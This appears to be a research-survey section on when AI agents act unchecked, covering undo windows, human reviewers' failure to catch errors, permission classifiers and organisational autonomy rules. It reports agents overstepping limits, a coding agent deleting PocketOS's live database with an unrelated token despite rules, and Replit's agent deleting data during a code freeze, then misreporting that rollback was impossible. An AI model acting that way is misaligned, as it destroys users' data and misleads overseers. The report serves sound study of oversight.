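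Suppose the shop plants errors in random invoices and finds that a checking program misses 20% of them. The program may miss more of the agent's own errors, because at the error rates used earlier, about 78% of those are on the smudged tenth of the invoices. If it misses 65% of errors on smudged invoices and 15% on clean ones, it catches 80% of the planted errors but only 46% of the agent's. The agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, so almost 1.1% go out with an undetected error, compared with the 0.4% implied by the planted errors. That makes ρ about 2.7. The break-even rule should use the 46% catch rate. At 40 cents a check, this raises the loss that justifies checking from $35 to about $53.

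The two programs in this example share only a difficulty with smudges, but two models trained on similar data may share other weaknesses. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. So a second model is often worth having, but a firm that multiplies the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail will overestimate how much it helps. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more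 capable.

Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, because AI companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each kind of error and measuring it again whenever either model changes. Nobody has tested Ghanem's broader hypothesis that AI systems that write, defend and attack software will all fail together if they share an origin.

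Simple programs often provide more independent checks. A script that compares the bank details on an invoice with those on file can't misread a refund policy or be convinced by a false explanation. But it finds only the errors that someone wrote it to find. And if the shop's written policy has the wrong refund deadline, the agent will apply it, the result will pass every check against the policy, and only someone who knows what the shop intended could catch the error.

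### Five criteria for an action

Ghanem uses five criteria to set the most autonomy an agent should have for a given action. In the shop, they might separate two jobs as follows:

| Criterion | Matching the bank statement to the ledger | Paying a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how bad would an error be? | Minor | Serious |
| Reversibility: can anyone undo it, and how fast? | Yes, by running it again | Perhaps not |
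| Time-criticality: is it too urgent for a person to review? | No | No |
| Verifiability: is there an independent check? | The totals must agree | No earlier details to compare |
| Adversarial exposure: could an attacker shape the input? | Unlikely, since the data comes from the bank | Yes, with a fake invoice |

Under Ghanem's rule, an agent can act unsupervised only if errors are minor, they can be undone quickly and automatically, a good independent check exists, and attackers can't easily interfere. Matching the statement meets these conditions. The agent may only advise on paying the new supplier, because a mistake would be serious and the decision is hard to verify. For tasks between these two extremes, the agent may act within limits that a person sets in advance, or prepare an action for a person to approve. A person must always decide whether to change the limits.

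The criteria can conflict. An action that is easy to undo and too urgent to review qualifies for autonomy within limits, but if it also lacks an independent check and takes input from strangers, it qualifies for advice only. The stricter answer seems safer. The rule also omits the agent's error rate, which FMEA includes as occurrence. FMEA, however, has no separate score for reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important criterion. A firm would benefit from considering both error rate and reversibility.

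### Noticing an error in time

The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it at acceptable cost. An error is recoverable only if someone notices it inside that window, with enough time left to act:

time to notice + time to reverse ≤ undo window

Suppose the shop has the following arrangements:

| Error | Who notices, and when | Undo window | Recoverable? |
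|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong supplier | The unpaid supplier, after 30 days | 1 day, while the bank can recall it | No |
| Confidential price list sent to a customer | The customer, within minutes | None | No |
| Wrong amount in a queued refund | The clerk, at three o'clock | Until the queue runs at four | Yes |
| Expense in the wrong category | The accountant, at year end | Until the shop files its accounts | Yes |

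The mistaken payment can be reversed for a day, but nobody notices it in time. The shop hears about the error in the price list almost immediately but cannot undo it.

An undo window reduces the cost asymmetry, the gap between the cost of a missed error and the cost of an unnecessary check. If the shop reverses a share q of wrong payments in time, at a cost of r each, the average cost of a missed error falls from L to q × r + (1 − q) × L. With the earlier figures for a $5,000 invoice, the clerk's $4 check stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 95%. The shop could raise q toward 95% by holding payments longer or asking suppliers to confirm receipt the same day.

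Some actions can reverse themselves. In one of Ghanem's examples, a security agent blocks an internet address, and the block expires automatically. A mistaken block therefore ends even if nobody notices the mistake.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms, noticed its agent's error almost at once but had no undo window it could use. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access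 token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. But the volume's backups had apparently been deleted with it, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

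The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, where deletion was immediate. A person deleting it from the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Eleven days earlier, another customer had asked Railway to recover a deleted volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the difference, but a customer could easily have missed it.

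Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, which presumably made the recovery possible. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. So the data still existed, but recovering it took about three days, and the rental firms' Saturday customers needed it back within a few hours.

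Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, complains that every Railway token had complete access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project or environment were available, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Each company had reason to blame the other. Still, a token limited to the staging environment would presumably have prevented the agent from deleting the live database, whatever its intent.

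PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken, which is weak evidence of why it acted but does show that the instructions weren't enough. Automatically blocking destructive commands would have been a stronger safeguard, as would requiring confirmation by typing the volume's name, provided that the agent couldn't do this itself. Typing the name would have taken a person a few seconds, which is very little compared with the damage it could have prevented.

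### Replit, July 2025

In an earlier incident, an agent denied that the user could undo its deletion, although he could. On his ninth day of trying out the coding platform Replit, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin discovered that its agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*.

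The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database. According to his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue*, he tried anyway and it worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, the undo window might have closed before anyone used it. The people affected at PocketOS also thought the data was gone while a copy survived. A company should practise restoring its data on a test copy before it needs to, and shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage for advice on repairing it.

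Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Ghanem points out that these measures change what the agent can damage, rather than giving it firmer instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, the loss of months of work on a finished season that can no longer air.

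### Lengthening the undo window

Backups protect data only if the same mistake can't destroy them. A copy on the same volume may help after a bad edit, but it is lost if someone deletes the volume. The backup therefore needs a separate location, and separate credentials so that the agent's token can't delete it there.

Delaying a deletion gives people time to react. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now covered deletions through the API. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, a request marks the volume and schedules its deletion, and the data stays in place until then. A delay suits deletions because software that depends on a missing database stops working, so someone usually notices well within 48 hours.

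Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent quietly alters data rather than deleting it. To undo the change, the firm needs a copy from before the change, so the undo window is as long as the firm keeps its backups. According to Railway's *Backups*, the service keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Suppose a customer uses all three schedules and an agent corrupts a price table today. If someone notices after ten days, every daily backup contains the error, but a weekly one from before it survives. After 100 days, every scheduled backup contains the error.

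Restoring a backup also discards correct work done since the backup. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that a restore replaces the current data, which users can then get back only with help from Replit's support staff. For a corrupted price table, it would usually be better to copy just that table from the backup.

Another method is to postpone the irreversible step. Safin and Balta distinguish between changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and commitments that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. In their example, a caseworker can correct an agent's pending note, but reversing a completed filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Railway's dashboard similarly holds changes in a list until the user deploys them. A staging environment goes further by giving the agent a separate copy to work on. According to Replit's *Development and production*,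 a published app now gets its own database, separate from the one used to build it. The credentials have to be separate too, because the PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live data.

A daily spending cap protects the shop less when payments are reviewed less often. A cap of $20,000 a day limits the loss between reviews to $20,000 if the shop reviews payments every evening, but to $140,000 if it reviews them weekly.

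### Small errors that add up

Many small errors can cause a large loss even if the shop could easily reverse any one of them. Suppose the refund agent misreads the policy on delivery charges and wrongly refunds $8 on 5% of its 1,000 weekly requests. Each error looks harmless because the shop could charge that customer again, but the agent makes 50 of them a week. If nobody notices for six months, the shop has lost $10,400 across 1,300 customers. If it takes $10 of a clerk's time to correct each error, fixing them all would cost $13,000, which is more than the shop would get back, so it would do better to write off the money.

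A daily cap wouldn't prevent this, because the errors add only about $57 a day to the normal total. A rule that exempts small refunds from review wouldn't prevent it either, because all the mistaken refunds are small. But if a clerk looked at 40 random requests each week and recognised the error on sight, the clerk would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98% chance within two. The shop could then correct the agent's instructions after losing about $800.

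## Do human reviewers catch agents' errors?

A check is only useful if the reviewer recognises mistakes, and there is now a lot of evidence that people often don't. One of the largest tests involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

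Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic classifier, which judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. If the shop's clerk caught errors at the testers' rate rather than 80% of the time, the break-even loss for checking an invoice would rise from $260 to about $1,480.

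Even the 13.6% figure may overstate how well the testers recognized dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, so some of the refusals could have been luck. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. Although the groups are different, the testers' 5% refusal rate late in a session is close enough to 3% to suggest that tired testers could barely tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

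### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that they read plans more closely. That is plausible, but users may also reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, while they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

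Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier.

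These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either kind of session goes wrong. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 classifier sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 classifier sessions would then contain serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, manual approval would look much worse. Users may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt, because users can give standing permission for certain commands. Still, the comparison shows that serious harm gets through in sessions where a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions.

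### How far to trust the experiment

The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder, but people who know that someone is evaluating them tend to be more careful than usual. The stakes can't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were equally low throughout the session. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, though, so part of the fall might be due to a larger share of careless people in the group that reached 50.

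Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results to justify making the classifier the default. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. An outside stress test of an earlier version, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This is mainly a reason to doubt the classifier. The finding about people is easier to believe because it agrees with decades of research by people with no commercial interest in coding agents.

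Despite the 13.6% result, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewing one change that you know is important is a different task from approving a prompt after dozens of others in the same afternoon.

### Why people approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system and that the radiologists could ignore. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion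 was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%.

The testers probably got worse during a session because of fatigue, as each harmless prompt uses up a little of their attention. Automation bias doesn't explain this decline. IMDA lists both "alert fatigue" and automation bias as reasons why constant human approval can fail as a safeguard.

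The third mechanism is the prevalence effect, by which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Psychologists usually study it by asking people to find a target in a picture, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite similar results across many tasks and among professional radiologists and airport screeners.

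Caruso and colleagues explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. When targets become rare, sensitivity stays about the same, but people require more evidence, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

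Approving everything without looking is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a clerk who does this is right 99% of the time. It is a bad policy only because a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary query.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a simpler explanation. When there is rarely anything to find, people's attention drifts, and they miss the target because they have stopped looking. An employer might help a clerk whose mind wanders by shortening shifts, but this would do less for a clerk who demands too much evidence.

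### When a better agent has a worse reviewer

All three mechanisms suggest that a more reliable agent can make its reviewer worse at catching errors. It gives the reviewer more reason to trust it, more harmless work to approve and fewer errors to find. Human-factors researchers call this the automation conundrum. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* defines it as supervisors becoming less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

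When errors become rarer, fewer can go undetected even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose about fourfold, so the number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12. But a firm that expects its reviewer to keep catching the same share of errors will overestimate how safe it has become.

Suppose the shop's agent improves from 2% errors to 0.5%, but the clerk, who now sees few mistakes, catches 40% of them instead of 80%. The share of invoices with an undetected error falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, not to the 0.1% the shop would have expected if the clerk still caught 80%. If the clerk caught only 10%, the share would rise to 0.45%, and the shop would have been better off with the old agent and the clerk's original detection rate. Even at a detection rate of 40%, the break-even loss would rise from $260 to $2,010.

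People can also trust reliable machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people relied more heavily on systems that were more reliable, but still less than that reliability warranted. A reviewer can therefore waste time questioning good work and still approve the rare output with an error.

### Reviewing finished work

Approving a command takes a second or two and often interrupts another task. Reviewers of finished work have more time and more to look at, and they catch errors more reliably, but not by enough to make review dependable.

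*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it failed the supplied tests, and in a third it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

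In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied tests, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in 5 of those they didn't understand the evidence.

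Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to the success rate. Success rates also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but the prevalence effect would predict the same result. Two-thirds of the agent's work in this experiment was faulty. Reviewers of a good agent see far fewer errors, and may catch a smaller share of them.

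In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent on several tasks at once. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a clear account of an agent's steps can reassure a reviewer even when one of the steps is wrong.

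Doctors can also miss errors in AI-written drafts. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some containing planted errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Human review does work well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers expected errors because they were very common, and a wrongly transcribed word often looks wrong on the page. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A clerk who checks a good agent's invoices is in nearly the opposite position, because errors are rare and a wrong amount looks like a right one.

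Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and that research on how people supervise AI at work has barely begun. The exact detection rates will therefore not transfer from one workplace to another, and a firm that needs to know its own rate will have to measure it.

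### Fewer and larger checkpoints

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval less often. IMDA recommends that organisations keep human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Instead of approving every refund, the clerk in the shop might review only large refunds, payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details.

Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they could have been very tired. Reviewers also need questions they can judge. It is hard to decide whether to allow a command without knowing its purpose, while a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. IMDA suggests keeping requests short, stating the risk, and letting people edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. For high-risk actions,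 reviewers could be required to write down a reason before approving or rejecting, which would at least prevent reflexive approval.

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Its 12 users found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that helped people check court filings by citing the relevant passages. Its users made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, for example, and did most of the checks significantly faster. The citations may explain the difference, since they let a reviewer check a claim against its source, which a summary of the agent's reasoning doesn't.

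Adding reviewers does not always catch more errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people would miss an error, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single reviewer is. A firm with several reviewers would do better to let any one of them stop an action, though it would have more false alarms.

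### Seeded errors

To keep screeners alert, airport software occasionally projects a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight away if they have spotted it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 trials with known answers to 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the real targets, with almost no extra false alarms.

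In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues increased the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers from 20% to 50%. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports the same trade-off, from a study where bursts of frequent targets were the only remedy that increased detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

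The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, seeding helped most with the letter planted most often. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, its clerk may get better at finding wrong amounts but not at noticing a changed bank account.

Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices a week and the shop adds 80 faulty ones. The clerk now sees an error in about 9% of invoices instead of 2%. If the extra checks cost $320 a week and raise the clerk's detection rate from 60% to 80%, the clerk catches four more real errors a week. The checks then pay for themselves if each additional catch saves more than $80, leaving aside the time spent on false alarms. The payment system must block payment of the planted invoices even if the clerk approves them.

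Seeded errors also let a firm interpret its other records. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving without reading. But a low override rate could also mean that the agent makes few errors. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 invoices, 20 of which are wrong, and each rejects 20. One finds 16 of the errors and rejects 4 good invoices, while the other picks 20 at random and probably finds none. Their override rates are identical, so the firm would need seeded errors to learn which clerk is catching mistakes.

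Response times have a similar weakness. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. A clerk who approves a long contract in two seconds clearly hasn't read it, but one who takes five minutes may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

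## What rules do organisations use to decide which tasks go unchecked?

Since reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, an organisation has to decide which tasks are worth reviewing. Government agencies and business schools have published rules for this, and researchers have begun to measure how much freedom agents get in practice. Under the rules and in practice, agents generally get the most freedom where little can go wrong. But people supervise agents less on hard tasks than on easy ones, which is the opposite of what the rules would suggest.

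### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations judge how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data or reach outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Failure is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, handles a complex task, can receive information from outsiders, is run by another company, or is part of a system with many interacting parts.

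IMDA's only guidance on tolerance for error is a contrast between an agent that executes financial transactions, which need high accuracy, and one that summarises internal meetings. It gives no number for tolerable error and no method for finding one. The organisation has to decide for itself whether the risk that remains after adding safeguards is tolerable. The break-even calculation could help, at least for losses that a firm can express in money.

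The list includes autonomy as a cause of risk, because a freer agent is harder to predict. But the organisation is using the list partly to decide how much autonomy to allow, so in practice it would have to assume a level of autonomy, assess the risk, and then adjust the level.

IMDA's list of checkpoints covers high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and anything the user has asked to approve. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. IMDA presumably doesn't intend a clerk to approve every email and refund, although a literal reading would require it. It calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical, and elsewhere mentions approval for payments "above a predefined amount", which the organisation has to choose.

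The companies in IMDA's case studies have handled such details differently. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs the user's permission to edit them or to run shell commands (direct instructions to the computer). Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This seems the wrong way round, because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command looks suspicious. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels and reviews the higher ones more heavily before deployment. The bank OCBC leaves final decisions on customers' sources of wealth to people.

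### The MIT matrix

Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, propose a simpler scheme from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. They based it on thirty interviews with executives at nine global companies. A decision is ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers, and risky if a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Combining the two gives four types:

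| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, and have a person monitor patterns | Consequential: let the AI act within limits, and have people handle exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: experiment, with people watching | Strategic: people decide, with AI analysis |

The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in early 2026. Selecting customers for a marketing campaign is routine there, upgrading a customer's phone plan is consequential, and writing campaign ideas is exploratory. Balancing power use across the network is strategic, so an agent only recommends what to do.

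The company sometimes checks more than the matrix requires. Marketers still review the customer lists that an agent selects, even though the decision is routine. Sebastian and colleagues expect the marketers to give the agent more autonomy as they gain confidence in it.

One New Zealand's leaders also decided that they must never give a customer a wrong price, and they use this rule to determine which customer decisions need a person. No company can guarantee zero errors, and human staff also misquote prices, so the rule makes more sense as a design requirement. For example, the agent could copy every price from the billing system, which could then reject any price that didn't match.

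### One phone upgrade under both rules

Suppose a customer asks the agent for a larger phone plan. The two schemes treat the request differently:

| | IMDA | Sebastian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is clear | Makes an error less likely | Makes the decision suitable for automation |
| The upgrade changes a contract and a bill | Hard to reverse, so a person should approve it | High risk, so the agent needs firm limits |
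| Result | The agent prepares the upgrade and a person approves it | The agent makes the upgrade and people handle exceptions |

The matrix and IMDA's list of checkpoints differ because only the matrix lets a clear right answer replace approval. One New Zealand concluded that having a person respond to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome. This seems right for phone plans, because software can compare the new bill with a fixed price list, and a clerk who approved hundreds of correct upgrades a day would soon stop reading them. But IMDA's stricter approach is safer where a single mistake could ruin the firm, even when the right answer is clear.

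The agent could resolve part of the disagreement by showing the customer the plan and price and waiting for them to confirm. A person would then have approved the action, and IMDA doesn't appear to require that person to be an employee. The customer would probably notice the wrong plan but might miss a slightly wrong price.

For other tasks, the matrix is stricter than IMDA's list. If an agent suggests slogans for an internal meeting, people would monitor the agent under the matrix because many answers are reasonable, but nothing on IMDA's list would require a checkpoint.

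### What the rules leave out

Neither scheme accounts for how likely anyone is to notice a mistake. Customers are more likely to complain if an agent overcharges them for an upgrade than if it undercharges them, so undercharging could continue for months. Yet the two errors are equally ambiguous and might cost the company the same per customer. Ghanem's criteria do include whether an independent check exists, and *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends giving agents work where actions are reversible and "errors remain inspectable". IMDA recommends extensive monitoring after deployment, but by then the organisation has already chosen the task.

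The schemes also don't use the agent's measured error rate or the cost of a check. IMDA's likelihood factors describe the kind of system and task, a rough substitute for counting mistakes, though IMDA does recommend testing agents before deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements.

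### How much freedom agents get

A February 2026 study by Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

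Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each call from its context. In their manual validation, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates leave out any later review by the customer, and Claude couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests.

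The 0.8% figure offers limited reassurance, because it means one action in 125, and an agent may take that many actions in a single job. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, such as programming, which made up nearly half the sample. A job might include a hundred harmless file reads and one payment, and only the payment would matter.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Few groups of actions scored high on both, which is consistent with the published rules. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks of computer systems averaged 1.1 and 8.0. Cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though some of those trades may have been simulated. If they were real, a person would probably have had to check many of them under IMDA's list.

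A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is the opposite of what the rules imply. IMDA says complexity makes errors more likely, which would normally be a reason for more supervision. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

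Data from Claude Code support the second explanation. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

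That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

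### Limits that developers build in

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed practitioners with 86 agents in use or on trial, mostly in technology, finance and corporate services. Of those who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than 5.

Some of these people may not strictly be supervising the agent. More than 90% of the agents serve human users, and an agent that answers an employee's question in four steps returns to a person because it has finished. The interviews are better evidence that the limits are deliberate. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports but can't change the live system. Other teams let agents write only in a sandbox,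 an isolated environment, until the work passes automatic checks. Many teams started with their own employees, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby.

These choices closely follow IMDA's factors, but the teams also had reasons IMDA doesn't list. Long chains of steps are slow, an agent may plan differently each time, and the teams often can't easily tell whether its work is right. Three-quarters of those interviewed had no formal benchmark for their agent, and a team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns about some errors only through later financial losses or delays for patients. Difficulty in detecting errors therefore seems to influence practice, even though the main rules omit it.

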